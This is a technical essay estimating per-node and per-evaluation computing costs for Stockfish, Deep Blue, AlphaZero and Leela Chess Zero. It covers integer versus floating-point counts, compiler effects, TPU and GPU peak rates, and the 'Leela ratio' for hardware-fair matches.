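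Each input has a column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of all the inputs that are true. Its output, called the accumulator, is 256 16-bit integers for each king. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so nearly all the inputs are false, and adding up the columns takes at most 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 additions. Multiplying every input by its weights would instead take 40,960 × 256 × 2, or about 21 million, multiplications.

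Most of those additions are also unnecessary, because a move changes little of the board. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the program updates the accumulator whenever it makes or takes back a move. For an ordinary move, it subtracts the column for the piece's old square and adds the one for its new square, which takes 2 × 256 × 2 = 1,024 operations. A capture subtracts a third column, for a total of 1,536. A king move takes more operations because it changes every input relative to that king, so the program must rebuild that half of the accumulator.

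The 512 numbers in the accumulator then pass through layers with 32, 32 and 1 outputs. The program calculates these in full each time:

512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 1 = 17,440 multiplications

Counting an addition with each multiplication gives 34,880 operations. Updating the first layer after an ordinary move brings the total to about 36,000 per evaluation. That layer contains more than 99% of the network's weights but accounts for only about 3% of the arithmetic.

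All of this uses small whole numbers, so a processor can handle more of them at once. A 256-bit vector instruction can process 32 numbers if they are 8-bit, but only eight if they are 32-bit. The actual speedup depends on the code. Buijs (2021), in *Basic NNUE questions*, reported that his own 8-bit version ran only about 10% faster than his 16-bit version, and he thought the gain too small to justify the loss of accuracy. Another participant replied that rounding to 8 bits changed Stockfish's scores by no more than about a tenth of a pawn in most positions.

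Later networks are wider. In Stockfish 15, the first of the small layers has 1,024 inputs and 16 outputs, so it requires 1,024 × 16 × 2 = 32,768 operations. With the update and the other layers, an evaluation takes about 39,000 operations. Version 16.1, released in 2024, dropped the classical evaluation and added a second, smaller network for lopsided positions. Version 17 widened the main network's layer to 3,072 inputs, which raises the total to about 115,000 operations. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that record which pieces threaten which, so a single move changes more inputs.

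Based on its layer sizes, a current network needs roughly 40,000 to 120,000 integer operations per evaluation. Stockfish does somewhat fewer because it skips groups of inputs that are zero. It also doesn't run the network at every node, since it can reuse an evaluation stored from an earlier visit to the same position.

### From the inner loop to a node

A short loop does the multiplications in the small layers, and *Workload Analysis* lists the instructions each compiler produced for it. One complete run of the loop multiplies each of 1,024 inputs by its own weight and adds the products to give one output.

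| Compiler and setting | Inputs per pass | Instructions per pass | Passes | Instructions per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 14, basic | 16 | 28 | 64 | 1,792 |
| GCC 15, basic | 16 | 17 | 64 | 1,088 |
| GCC 14, all instructions | 32 | 5 | 32 | 160 |

The build in each row performs the same 2,048 operations. The basic instruction set cannot multiply 8-bit numbers in the way the network needs, so the compiler has to add instructions that widen them to 16 bits, and GCC 14 does this inefficiently. Newer Intel processors have one instruction that multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to running totals. One instruction can therefore correspond to about one operation or about 13, depending on the build.

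These counts can also be used to estimate instructions per node. In the fastest NNUE run, the processor executed 13.2 billion of the special multiply-and-add instructions. Ignoring the smaller layers, each evaluation needs 32 of them for each of 16 outputs, or 512 in total, which implies about 26 million evaluations. The other two builds provide a check. GCC 15 saves 704 instructions per output compared with GCC 14, or 11,264 per evaluation. It saved 326.8 billion over the run, which implies 29 million evaluations, reasonably close to the first estimate.

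Stockfish counts a node when it makes a move, and it normally runs the network at most once per node, so the search visited at least 26 million nodes. The fastest build therefore averaged at most about 17,000 instructions per node, and the basic GCC 14 build averaged at most 52,000.

The true averages are lower, by an amount that depends on the node rate. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, assumes 1 million nodes per second when converting test games from seconds into nodes. In *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all three parts of the benchmark on an Intel server processor with a top speed of 3.8 billion cycles per second. The run took 987 billion instructions and averaged 1.67 per cycle, which at top speed is about 6.3 billion per second. At 1 million nodes per second, that would be about 6,300 instructions per node.

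A well-compiled Stockfish 15 plausibly executes 6,000 to 17,000 instructions per node, against Hsu's "up to 40,000" for Deep Blue's chip. A difference in compilers could account for a gap of this size. Lin and colleagues found that the program compiled with GCC 13 needed 4.8 times as many instructions for the same search as the one compiled with GCC 15. Multiplying 6,300 by 4.8 gives about 30,000 instructions per node, which is close to Hsu's figure, without adding any chess knowledge to the program.

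The number of instructions is also not proportional to the time they take. The GCC 15 version ran in 42% of the time with 21% of the instructions, because it completed only half as many per cycle. The same benchmark took 1.45 times as many instructions on an Arm processor as on the Intel one. *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of up to three times between GCC 13 and GCC 15. An instruction count for a chess engine therefore means little without the compiler version, which the paper recommends that studies always report.

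An older engine, Hyatt's Crafty, provides a firmer upper limit on instructions per node. Quisinsky (2004), in *Dual Xeon 2.8 GHz, Crafty 19.09 bench, cann't understand it (part 1)*, measured Crafty at 1.03 million nodes per second on one thread of a 2.8 GHz processor, or about 2,700 cycles per node. That generation of Intel processors could complete at most three instructions per cycle, so Crafty used no more than about 8,200 instructions per node, and probably far fewer. An instruction equivalent of 40,000 per node would therefore be too high for Crafty by a factor of about five or more.

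### Why the FLOP count is close to zero

Stockfish does a lot of arithmetic, but almost none of it is floating-point. *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya, 2026) measured the floating-point rate of every program in the suite. Stockfish ran at 0.00 billion FLOP per second, compared with 23.42 billion for a fluid-dynamics program.

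Stockfish still made heavy use of the processor's vector units, and 39.8% of the vector instructions it executed were 512 bits wide, the widest kind. The network is a likelier explanation for this than the one Kashyap and colleagues give, which is operations on the 64-bit numbers that represent the board. *Workload Analysis* found that the first NNUE run spent 81% of its time in the network's evaluation function when the compiler used the basic setting.

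In the fastest run, Stockfish performed about 26 million evaluations in 32 seconds on one core. At 39,000 operations each, that is roughly 31 billion integer operations per second. The core executed 14 billion instructions per second over the same period. A strict FLOP count for the run would be zero, because it leaves out integer operations. The integer operation count is the most useful of the three for comparing Stockfish with AlphaZero, provided that the comparison also states that the operations are on 8- and 16-bit integers.

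The boundary between integer and floating-point is less clear for other programs. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPEC CPU* that the consortium used to classify a program as floating-point if over 10% of its instructions were floating-point, and as integer if under 1% were. Many candidates for the new suite fell in between, partly because programs that calculate with integers now often use floating-point instructions to move data. The committee decided those cases individually. Stockfish is in the integer group.

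### What a MIPS rating hides

Instruction counters are no help with results that people recorded on old machines without them. The usual substitute is to divide the machine's MIPS rating by its node rate. Two Stockfish 9 benchmarks that circulate online illustrate the problem:

| | AMD Ryzen 1800 | Pentium-150 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (MIPS) | 304,510 | 282 |
| Nodes per second | 14,377,000 | 5,626 |
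| Nodes per second per MIPS | 47 | 20 |
| Implied instructions per node | 21,200 | 50,100 |

The last row is 1 million divided by the unrounded value in the row above it. An online comment comparing these machines swaps their ratios, giving 20 for the Ryzen and 47 for the Pentium. Its explanation, that newer machines have faster memory, fits the correct order.

The two results fall on either side of Hsu's 40,000, but neither is a count of instructions. The Ryzen has eight cores with a base speed of 3.6 billion cycles per second. To execute 304,510 million instructions per second at that speed, each core would have to complete 10.6 instructions per cycle, which is more than it can sustain. A common rating, Dhrystone MIPS, divides a machine's speed on a small test program by the speed of a VAX-11/780, a 1977 computer that scores 1 by convention. This ratio doesn't depend on how many instructions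 either machine executed.

Clock speed gives a better estimate. The Ryzen's eight cores each ran at 3.6 billion cycles per second and together searched 14.377 million nodes per second, which is about 2,000 cycles per node. Stockfish 9 had only the classical evaluation, which averaged two instructions per cycle in the SPEC run on the i9. At that rate, the Ryzen executed about 4,000 instructions per node, a fifth of the estimate from its MIPS rating.

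The Pentium's rating corresponds to 1.9 instructions per cycle, just under its maximum of two. A chess program would rarely get near that, because it keeps looking up positions in a table too large for the processor's fast memory and has to wait for the data. Even on the i9, these lookups took 18% of the time in the classical run. If the Pentium ran half an instruction per cycle, a figure chosen only for illustration, its 26,700 cycles per node would mean about 13,000 instructions. It does need more instructions than the Ryzen's 4,000, because it handles 32 bits at a time and most operations on a 64-bit board take it at least two instructions.

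A longer list of posted Stockfish 8 results goes back to the 386. The last column is clock speed divided by node rate. For the newest processor, the clock speed is the total for all 16 cores, each at its base speed of 3.4 billion cycles per second.

| Processor | Year | Nodes per second | Cycles per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 12,100 |
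| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 3,900 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 | 760 |

The node rate rose by a factor of about 71,000. Higher clock speed accounts for a factor of 103, more cores for 16, and fewer cycles per node for the remaining 43. Cycles per node fell as processors began to complete several instructions per cycle, handle 64-bit numbers directly and keep more data in cache. A conversion based only on clock speed and cores would underestimate the increase by a factor of 43.

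The list also shows how rough such data are. The 75 MHz Pentium searched faster than the 150 MHz Pentium in the earlier pair, but the two ran different versions of Stockfish, probably with different builds and table sizes. Their cycles per node differ by a factor of 2.2, almost as much as the factor of 2.4 between the Ryzen and the 150 MHz Pentium in nodes per MIPS. The factor of 2.4 is therefore weak evidence about hardware.

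### A chess engine as a yardstick for processors

The SPEC benchmark avoids many of these problems by fixing everything except the machine and the compiler. Madhav and colleagues describe the aim as an identical amount of work on every system, so the committee removes anything that could make a program run differently, such as hardware random numbers or clock readings. If one processor finishes in half the time of another, it searches the same nodes twice as fast. The benchmark is a better basis for converting between processors than a MIPS rating because it runs a real chess program with realistic memory demands.

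The SPEC benchmark differs slightly from the Stockfish that people use. Stockfish's developers wrote special code for the vector instructions of each common processor. SPEC replaced it with ordinary C++ that any compiler can translate, so the speed depends on which instructions the compiler chooses. On the i9, the benchmark took 196 seconds with the basic compiler setting and 105 seconds with all instructions allowed. SPEC calculates the score by dividing a reference time of 1,260 seconds by the measured time, so the same processor scored 6.4 with the first setting and 12 with the second.

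The committee rejected two programs that run language and speech models because, without their hand-tuned code, they spent 95% of their time in one inefficient loop. Stockfish has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the first NNUE run, the evaluation function's share of the running time fell from 81% to 54% once the compiler could use all the processor's instructions. The build with all the instructions available is the better guide for a conversion because it is closer to what a user would download.

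The benchmark also can't run on a personal computer from 1997, because its table of stored positions takes up 1,600 megabytes, far more than such a machine could hold. Anyone comparing a Pentium with a modern processor still has to rely on posted results with smaller tables. The benchmark is fixed at Stockfish 15, and one of its runs is devoted to an evaluation that Stockfish no longer has. It can compare two processors that run that version, but it doesn't measure how much work a node takes in Stockfish 18 or in Leela Chess Zero.

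### Nodes across versions and threads

Even Stockfish's own node rates are hard to compare between versions, because both the nodes and the work per node change. One cause is pruning, or discarding moves without searching them properly. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, most pruning techniques raise the node rate of a program that counts a node on entering the search function. Suppose a program counts 100 million nodes and immediately discards 40 million of them. If a programmer moves the counter below the pruning test, the same search counts as 60 million nodes, and its instructions per node rise by two-thirds.

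Engine programmers have argued for decades about where in the program to count nodes. Hyatt (1996), in *quiescent vs non-quiescent node counting*, explained that Crafty counted main-search and quiescence-search nodes separately. A position at the edge of the main search counted as a quiescence node even if the program didn't try any captures there. A participant in *What is the Ideal Output for Understanding a Chess Engine?* described programs that process "fractional nodes", for instance by making a move without generating the replies to it. Published node rates rarely come with an explanation of which of these the program includes.

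Changing the evaluation also changes which tree the program searches, because the classical evaluation and NNUE rank moves differently. The number of nodes can therefore differ even when the search depth is the same. In the SPEC benchmark, the six positions took 454 billion instructions with the classical evaluation and bit counting, and 447 billion with NNUE and all instructions allowed, but these similar totals do not show that the two evaluations use the same number of instructions per node.

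Nodes added by extra threads contribute less than those of a single-threaded search. When Quisinsky ran Crafty on two threads instead of one, the node rate rose by 53%, but the program also searched 7% more nodes to complete the same test. It took 59 seconds instead of 84, so its speed rose by only 42%. *Useful data* measures the loss in playing strength. In fast games, Stockfish with 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes to play as well as a single-threaded search, and the loss was smaller when each side could search more nodes. On that basis, 64 threads at 1 million nodes per second each would be equivalent to about 32 million single-threaded nodes per second, although the processor executes the instructions for all 64 million.

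SPEC limits its version to one thread to keep the search repeatable. When several threads share a table of stored positions, small differences in timing change what each thread finds there, so the search takes a different path each run. The number of nodes then varies even on the same machine, so measuring instructions per node with many threads requires averaging over repeated runs.

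## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in operations per network evaluation

A Stockfish node takes a few thousand instructions, and the number varies with the position, the compiler and the processor. AlphaZero does far more computation per node, but the amount is easier to work out because its network does the same multiplications and additions for every position. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders cannot measure these operations directly, but they can calculate their number from the number and size of the network's layers.

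### Counting one evaluation

The network's input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. According to the preprint by Silver and colleagues, each of the last eight positions has 14 planes recording its pieces and repetitions, and seven more planes hold the side to move, castling rights and move counts.

Most of the operations occur in convolutional layers. For each square, such a layer multiplies every number in the 3 × 3 block of squares centred on it by a weight and adds up the products. One set of weights, called a filter, produces one number per square. AlphaZero's layers have 256 filters, so each layer passes 256 numbers per square, called channels, to the next.

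*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) says that AlphaZero has the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. AlphaGo Zero had a 20-block and a 40-block version, so this does not specify the network's depth. *A0 policy head ambiguity*, by Shawul, quotes the fuller description in the article's supplement, which gives one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks of two layers each. The network then has two output sections, a policy head for the move probabilities and a value head for the expected result.

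One layer inside a block therefore takes

64 squares × 9 neighbouring squares × 256 channels × 256 filters = 37.7 million multiply-adds

and the 19 blocks contain 38 such layers. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives:

| Part of the network | Multiply-adds (millions) | Operations (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (119 planes to 256 channels) | 17.5 | 35 |
| 38 layers in the residual blocks | 1,434.5 | 2,869 |
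| Policy head, if its filters are 3 × 3 | 48.5 | 97 |
| Total | 1,500.5 | 3,001 |

The quoted description does not give a filter size for the policy head. With 1 × 1 filters, the total would be 2.91 billion operations, or 3% lower. The value head is even smaller than the policy head. The residual blocks alone account for 2.87 billion operations, which is close enough to the total for every comparison below and about 70,000 times the 39,000 operations in one evaluation by Stockfish 15's network.

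Two counting conventions change the result more than the heads do. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) notes that some authors count each multiply-add as one operation, which would halve the figure to 1.43 billion. The second convention is whether to count multiplications by the zeros that the program fills in where a 3 × 3 block extends past the edge of the board. These make up about 16% of the multiplications. Leaving them out would reduce the count to 2.4 billion, but hardware that handles the whole grid uniformly still performs them.

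### From evaluations to the TPU's peak

The *Science* article gives AlphaZero's speed as 60,000 positions per second, against 80,000 in the preprint. In the forum thread *Alphazero news*, a DeepMind employee who worked on the project explained the difference. He believed that the earlier figure came from the starting position, whereas the later one covers all moves. The later figure is therefore the better one for whole games:

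60,000 positions per second × 2.87 billion operations = 172 trillion operations per second

At 80,000 positions per second, the result would be 230 trillion operations per second. Both figures assume one full network evaluation for each position. This slightly overstates the work, since AlphaZero scores finished games from the rules without using the network.

AlphaZero played on four first-generation TPUs. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the chip's core as a 256 × 256 grid of units that each complete a multiply-add in every cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, its peak is

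65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

or 368 trillion for four chips. AlphaZero's 172 trillion is 47% of that, and the preprint's speed would make it 62%.

A layer with 256 channels and 256 filters fills the TPU's grid exactly. For each of the nine squares a filter covers, the chip needs 64 cycles to process one board, so a layer takes 576 cycles and the 38 layers take 21,888. With no idle cycles, one TPU would evaluate about 32,000 positions per second, and four would evaluate 128,000. The cycle count includes multiplications by the zeros outside the board, so the higher count of 2.87 billion operations per evaluation applies to this chip.

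Jouppi and colleagues also measured networks in regular use, which helps in judging whether 47% is plausible. One of their two convolutional networks ran at 86 trillion operations per second, 93% of the peak, and the other at only 14.1 trillion. They say that one of the two was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, but they don't say which. It is almost certainly the faster one, because the chip used each of that network's weights 2,888 times per batch of eight positions, or 361 times per position, and a Go board has 361 points.

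The figure of 86 trillion operations per second excludes the time the TPU's host computer spent exchanging data with it, which for this network equalled 51% of the TPU's own running time. If the data exchange did not overlap with that running time, the rate drops to 86 ÷ 1.51, or 57 trillion. AlphaZero at 80,000 positions per second comes to 57.4 trillion per TPU. The close match between two different networks is partly luck, but it suggests that the operation count is about right.

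The same paper counts a multiply-add as two operations in its peak of 92 trillion operations per second, but as one in its figure of 2,888 operations per weight.

To reach 60,000 positions per second, the search also had to evaluate positions in batches. The network's 38 layers have 22.4 million weights, or 22.4 million bytes at 8 bits each, and the TPU reads weights from memory at 34 billion bytes per second. One pass through the network therefore takes at least 0.66 milliseconds, even for a single position. Four TPUs each evaluating one position at a time could reach only about 6,100 positions per second, so each had to evaluate about ten together.

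Monte Carlo tree search normally uses the result of each evaluation to choose the next position, so a program that collects ten positions at a time has to choose some of them with less information. Its count of positions per second therefore includes some that a sequential search would not have chosen, as it does for Deep Blue's parallel search.

### Eight-bit operations

The TPU reaches 92 trillion operations per second only when the weights and inputs are both 8-bit integers. It runs at half that speed if one of them is 16-bit and at a quarter if both are. Four TPUs peak at 368, 184 and 92 trillion operations per second, respectively.

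AlphaZero must therefore have done most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers. Its 172 trillion operations per second is above the 16-bit limit of 92 trillion, and the 230 trillion implied by the preprint is above the mixed-precision limit of 184 trillion. A strict FLOP count for its network would then be close to zero, as it is for Stockfish and Deep Blue's chess chips, and figures that give AlphaZero's playing compute in FLOP/s are really counts of integer operations.

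A graphics processor (GPU) running a network in 16-bit floating point does as many operations per evaluation as a chip running the same network in 8-bit integers, but each operation needs more circuitry. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, and that an 8-bit integer adder takes up 1/38 of the area of a 16-bit floating-point adder.

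Instructions are a reasonable unit for comparing ordinary processors with each other, but they are useless for comparing those processors with TPUs, because a single TPU instruction can start a whole matrix multiplication. TPU instructions take 10 to 20 cycles on average, so each TPU executes about 35 to 70 million per second, and AlphaZero's four execute 140 to 280 million. The upper figure is about the same as the 282 MIPS rating of a 150 MHz Pentium. AlphaZero's total works out to about 2,300 to 4,700 TPU instructions per position, close to the estimate of 4,000 instructions for Stockfish 9.

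### TPUs in terms of GPUs and processor cores

In *AlphaZero*, a DeepMind company announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe a first-generation TPU as "roughly similar in inference speed" to a Titan V, a GPU that Nvidia sold to the public, although the architectures are "not directly comparable". Inference means running a trained network.

Nvidia rated the Titan V at 110 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 20% above the TPU's 8-bit peak. Each of AlphaZero's TPUs evaluated 15,000 positions per second, which took 43 trillion operations. A Titan V would match that at 39% of its peak, so DeepMind's comparison of the two chips is believable. They might not be equally fast on a different network.

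Converting TPUs into processor cores is much less reliable. In the forum thread *AlphaGo and Stockfish played on similar hardware*, vvarkey estimated that four TPUs equal "at least 1080 cores" by multiplying 4 by 18 by 15. Jouppi and colleagues report that a TPU is about 15 times as fast as an 18-core Intel processor. But the 15 is an average over six networks, and the speed advantage on individual networks ranged from 1.2 to 71, which would give anywhere from 86 to 5,112 cores. For the network that appears to be AlphaGo, the advantage was 40.3, which gives about 2,900 cores.

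The figure of 2,900 cores depends on the software. The Intel processor was running in floating point, and an 8-bit version of one network ran about 3.5 times faster. If AlphaGo's network sped up as much, the figure would fall to about 830 cores. Stockfish played on 44 cores and could not use a TPU, so none of these figures describes extra hardware for it.

The count of 172 trillion leaves out the 44 processor cores in AlphaZero's machine. Assuming 2.3 billion cycles per second and three instructions per cycle, both generous for a program that waits for data from memory, the cores would add 0.3 trillion instructions per second, or 0.2%. They can still limit the speed if they don't supply positions fast enough to keep the TPUs busy.

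### Beside Deep Blue and Stockfish

AlphaZero visited far fewer nodes per second than Deep Blue and did far more arithmetic at each. How much more computing it did overall depends on which estimate of Deep Blue's work one accepts:

| Unit and basis for Deep Blue | Deep Blue, per second | AlphaZero, per second | AlphaZero ÷ Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, match average | 126 million | 60,000 | 1/2,100 |
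| Nodes, Hsu's sustained rate | 200 million | 60,000 | 1/3,300 |
| Operations, 200 million × 40,000 | 8 trillion | 172 trillion | 22 |
| Operations, 126 million × 40,000 | 5.0 trillion | 172 trillion | 34 |
| Operations, 126 million × 10,000 | 1.3 trillion | 172 trillion | 140 |
| Linpack result | 11.38 billion | 172 trillion | 15,000 |

The last ratio is the least useful, because the Linpack result leaves out the chess chips.

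All these ratios compare two machines, each running at its own speed, so they don't measure gains in algorithmic efficiency. AlphaZero was much stronger than Deep Blue and would have needed only a fraction of its own speed to play equally well.

The *Science* article reports a match against Stockfish that comes closer to a comparison at equal strength. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about a ten-thousandth as many positions, so it was at least 10,000 times as efficient measured by nodes searched. Stockfish searched 60 million nodes per second at 4,000 instructions per node, or about 240 billion instructions per second. AlphaZero did roughly 700 times as many operations per second, so with a tenth of the time it did about 70 times as many per move. Measured by operations, it may therefore have been up to 70 times less efficient than Stockfish,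 depending on how much more time it could have given up without losing.

AlphaZero searched tens of thousands of moves per second and conventional engines searched tens of millions, but a graphic in DeepMind's announcement labeled these figures "per decision". The match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In 15 seconds, AlphaZero would search 900,000 positions and perform 2.6 quadrillion operations.

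### Leela's networks

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes how volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero from DeepMind's papers as Leela Chess Zero. Leela's code and weights are public, so anyone can check the size and speed of its networks.

Leela's networks vary greatly in size. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists early ones from 6 blocks with 64 filters to 20 blocks with 256, and Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* gives a typical size of 24 blocks with 320. The number of operations per evaluation rises with the number of blocks and the square of the number of filters. The smallest of these networks takes about 57 million operations and the largest 5.7 billion, a hundred times as many. A node rate for Leela therefore means little without the name of the network. Jouppi and colleagues make the same complaint about "inferences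 per second" as a measure of hardware, because the same TPU ran one network at 360,000 and another at 4,700.

The newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes the change to how slowly information crosses the board in a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer moves information only one square, so a piece on h8 cannot affect the numbers for a1 until seven layers later. A transformer layer uses a calculation called attention, which lets every square draw on information from every other square at once.

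BT4, the strongest network in that post, has a file name that includes "1024x15x32h": 1,024 numbers per square, 15 layers and 32 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within a layer. Its cost can be estimated from this shape. For each square, a layer multiplies the 1,024 numbers by four matrices of 1,024 × 1,024, which takes 4.2 million multiply-adds. Two further "feed-forward" matrices take 3.1 million if their inner width is 1,536, and comparing the square with the other squares takes 0.1 million. The total is

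7.5 million multiply-adds × 64 squares × 15 layers × 2 = 14.3 billion operations

or five times AlphaZero's network. BT4's method of encoding how squares relate to each other adds a smaller amount.

The inner width of the feed-forward layers is the least certain input. The developers report that BT4 needs less computation than T78, their strongest convolutional network, which has 40 blocks and 512 filters and takes 24.2 billion operations. BT4's inner width must therefore be less than four times its outer width, a common ratio in language models, because that would raise its total to 24.4 billion. At an inner width of 1,536, BT4 takes about 60% of T78's operations. The developers also report that BT4 is nearly 300 Elo stronger than T78 when both play the policy head's first choice without searching.

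*Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur* (Jung, 2026) relays the announcement of a research paper on Lc0's BT4 architecture. According to the announcement, BT4 reaches state-of-the-art strength without search, using a twentieth of the parameters and FLOP.

"Without search" can mean two different amounts of computing. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network from DeepMind?* (2024) tests networks on chess puzzles in two ways. The policy test runs the network once and plays the move it ranks highest. The value test evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the move that leads to the best score. The value test typically gives results about 150 Elo higher, but in a position with 35 legal moves, BT4 needs about 500 billion operations for it, compared with 14 billion for the policy test. BT4 still scored higher in the policy test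 than DeepMind's best chess transformer did in the value test.

Dividing a GPU's peak rate by the operations per evaluation gives the most evaluations the GPU could do in a second. The table uses Nvidia's peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic, which are 110 trillion FLOP per second for the Titan V (2017), 312 trillion for the A100 (2020) and 989 trillion for the H100 (2022).

| Network | Operations per evaluation (billions) | Titan V | A100 | H100 |
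|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks × 128 | 0.38 | 291,000 | 826,000 | 2,620,000 |
| 20 blocks × 256 | 3.0 | 36,000 | 103,000 | 327,000 |
| 24 blocks × 320 | 5.7 | 19,000 | 55,000 | 175,000 |
| T78 (40 × 512) | 24.2 | 4,600 | 12,900 | 41,000 |
| BT4 | 14.3 | 7,700 | 21,800 | 69,000 |

The speeds in the table are calculated upper limits. BT4 on an A100 would evaluate between 6,500 and 16,000 positions per second at the utilization of 0.3 to 0.75 that Epoch AI found for most networks it tested. Leela's displayed speed can be higher because it also counts stored evaluations. The smallest networks would run far below these limits, because reaching them would require the processor to prepare millions of positions per second.

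### Why operation counts and speeds disagree

Leela's developers expected that 8-bit integers could make their networks 50% faster without loss of quality, according to a post of theirs that Srdja reproduces in *Lc0 Blog Post*. The number of operations per evaluation would stay the same. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that, among image and language networks, one network can even need fewer operations than another and still run more slowly.

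"The Efficiency Misnomer" compared networks by parameters, FLOP and measured speed, and found that the ranking depended on the measure. EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers designed to minimize FLOP, were among the most accurate for a given number of FLOP, while Swin Transformers were the most accurate for a given speed. In another test, a 48-layer transformer looked better than a shallower, wider one with a similar number of FLOP. The advantage largely disappeared when the two were compared by time, because a chip can do the work within a layer in parallel but has to finish one layer before it starts the next.

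Both findings apply to Leela. T78 has 80 convolutional layers in its blocks, which the GPU must run in order, while BT4 has 15 larger layers, so the ratio of their operations, about 1.7, does not determine how much faster BT4 runs. Operation counts based on the architecture also leave out the savings from faster ways to compute convolutions. Winograd's method, which many GPU libraries use, computes a 2 × 2 block of outputs with 16 multiplications instead of 36, but needs more additions. A GPU that uses it performs fewer operations than the table above lists, so it may appear to exceed its peak speed.

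Memory is another cause. *The Framework Tax* (2023) discusses evidence that the time a network takes often depends on moving data or starting each small task on the GPU, rather than on the arithmetic. Batch size matters for the same reason. Jouppi and colleagues ran one network on an Nvidia K80 at 13,461 inferences per second in batches of 16 and at 36,465 in batches of 64, which is 2.7 times as fast with the same number of operations per inference. A chess program can't simply use the larger batch, because it would have to select more positions before seeing any of the results.

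The measures agree much better within one family of networks. Dehghani and colleagues timed four versions of an image transformer that divide the image into patches of different sizes. The version that needed the most FLOP used 84 times as many as the version that needed the fewest, and took 65 times as long. Operation counts should be about as dependable for comparing Leela's larger convolutional networks with each other. They are less dependable for comparing T78 with BT4, and least dependable for comparing either with Stockfish.

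Their "GFLOPs" also need converting before they can be compared with the figures here. One version applies 86.6 million weights to 197 patches, which takes about 17 billion multiply-adds. The paper lists it at 17.63 billion FLOP, so it counts each multiply-add as one operation. On the same basis, BT4 would take 7.2 billion.

Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure and limiting efficiency claims to the hardware tested. For a chess network, that means giving at least the operations per evaluation, evaluations per second, GPU, precision and batch size.

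### The Leela ratio

Chess programmers had a more immediate problem: how to tell whether a match between Leela on a GPU and Stockfish on a CPU was fair. Many of them used the "Leela ratio":

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's nodes per second ÷ Stockfish's nodes per second

The constant, 875, is the preprint's 70 million positions per second for Stockfish divided by its 80,000 for AlphaZero. If Leela searches 40,000 nodes per second and Stockfish 35 million, the ratio is 1, and Leela is as fast relative to Stockfish as AlphaZero was in DeepMind's 2017 match. A ratio of 2 means Leela's relative speed is twice that.

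In *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, Kappe (2019) says he came up with the ratio when "the whole focus was around beating A0 [AlphaZero]" and people were posting "breathless" match results. By 2019 he regretted the name. He also agreed with another programmer that the ratio is useful for naively comparing test set-ups but useless for deciding what is balanced.

The verdict is fair, because the ratio depends on nodes staying the size they were in 2017. If Leela switches from 20 blocks of 256 filters to 10 blocks of 128, each evaluation takes an eighth of the operations, so the ratio rises from 1 to 8 on the same GPU at the same utilization. Switching to BT4 would lower it to about 0.2. Stockfish's nodes have also changed, because it now uses a neural network and the version in DeepMind's matches did not.

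The ratio also uses one published pair of speeds as its standard. The *Science* figures of 60 million positions per second for Stockfish and 60,000 for AlphaZero would make the constant 1,000. Under the original formula, AlphaZero's ratio in that later match was 0.875.

At a ratio of 1, Leela would do about 800 times as much computing as Stockfish. That ratio matches one AlphaZero-sized evaluation, which takes 2.87 billion operations, with 875 Stockfish nodes, which take 3.5 million instructions at 4,000 each. It reproduces the conditions of a particular match, which DeepMind set by giving each program the hardware it was designed for.

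Players have also tried to find how many Stockfish nodes equal one Leela node in strength. Jon Mike let Leela search 10 nodes per move, varied Stockfish 10's allowance, and put the break-even point at about 4,875 nodes, or 487 per Leela node. His results are too noisy for that precision. Against 7,750 Stockfish nodes, Leela still scored 45% over 54 games, which is within the margin of error of an even result, so the break-even ratio could be nearly 800. The ratio also changes with the length of the search. Leela won easily when it had one node and Stockfish had 750, so the ratio there must be well above 750.

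megamau, in *LC0 finally?*, tabulated a whole range of such odds against Stockfish 9, from one node per move upwards. He proposed that Leela would be level with AlphaZero once it drew even while searching a thousandth as many nodes. At that ratio, AlphaZero had won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against an earlier Stockfish. That is a score of 57%, or about 52 Elo better than even, so megamau's test is only approximate. But it fixes both the opponent and the strength, which the Leela ratio does not.

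### Leela on a 1990s processor

Running both programs on the same processor avoids converting between GPUs and CPUs. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament speed. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Because both figures are for the same type of processor, the factor of two applies to seconds, cycles and joules alike.

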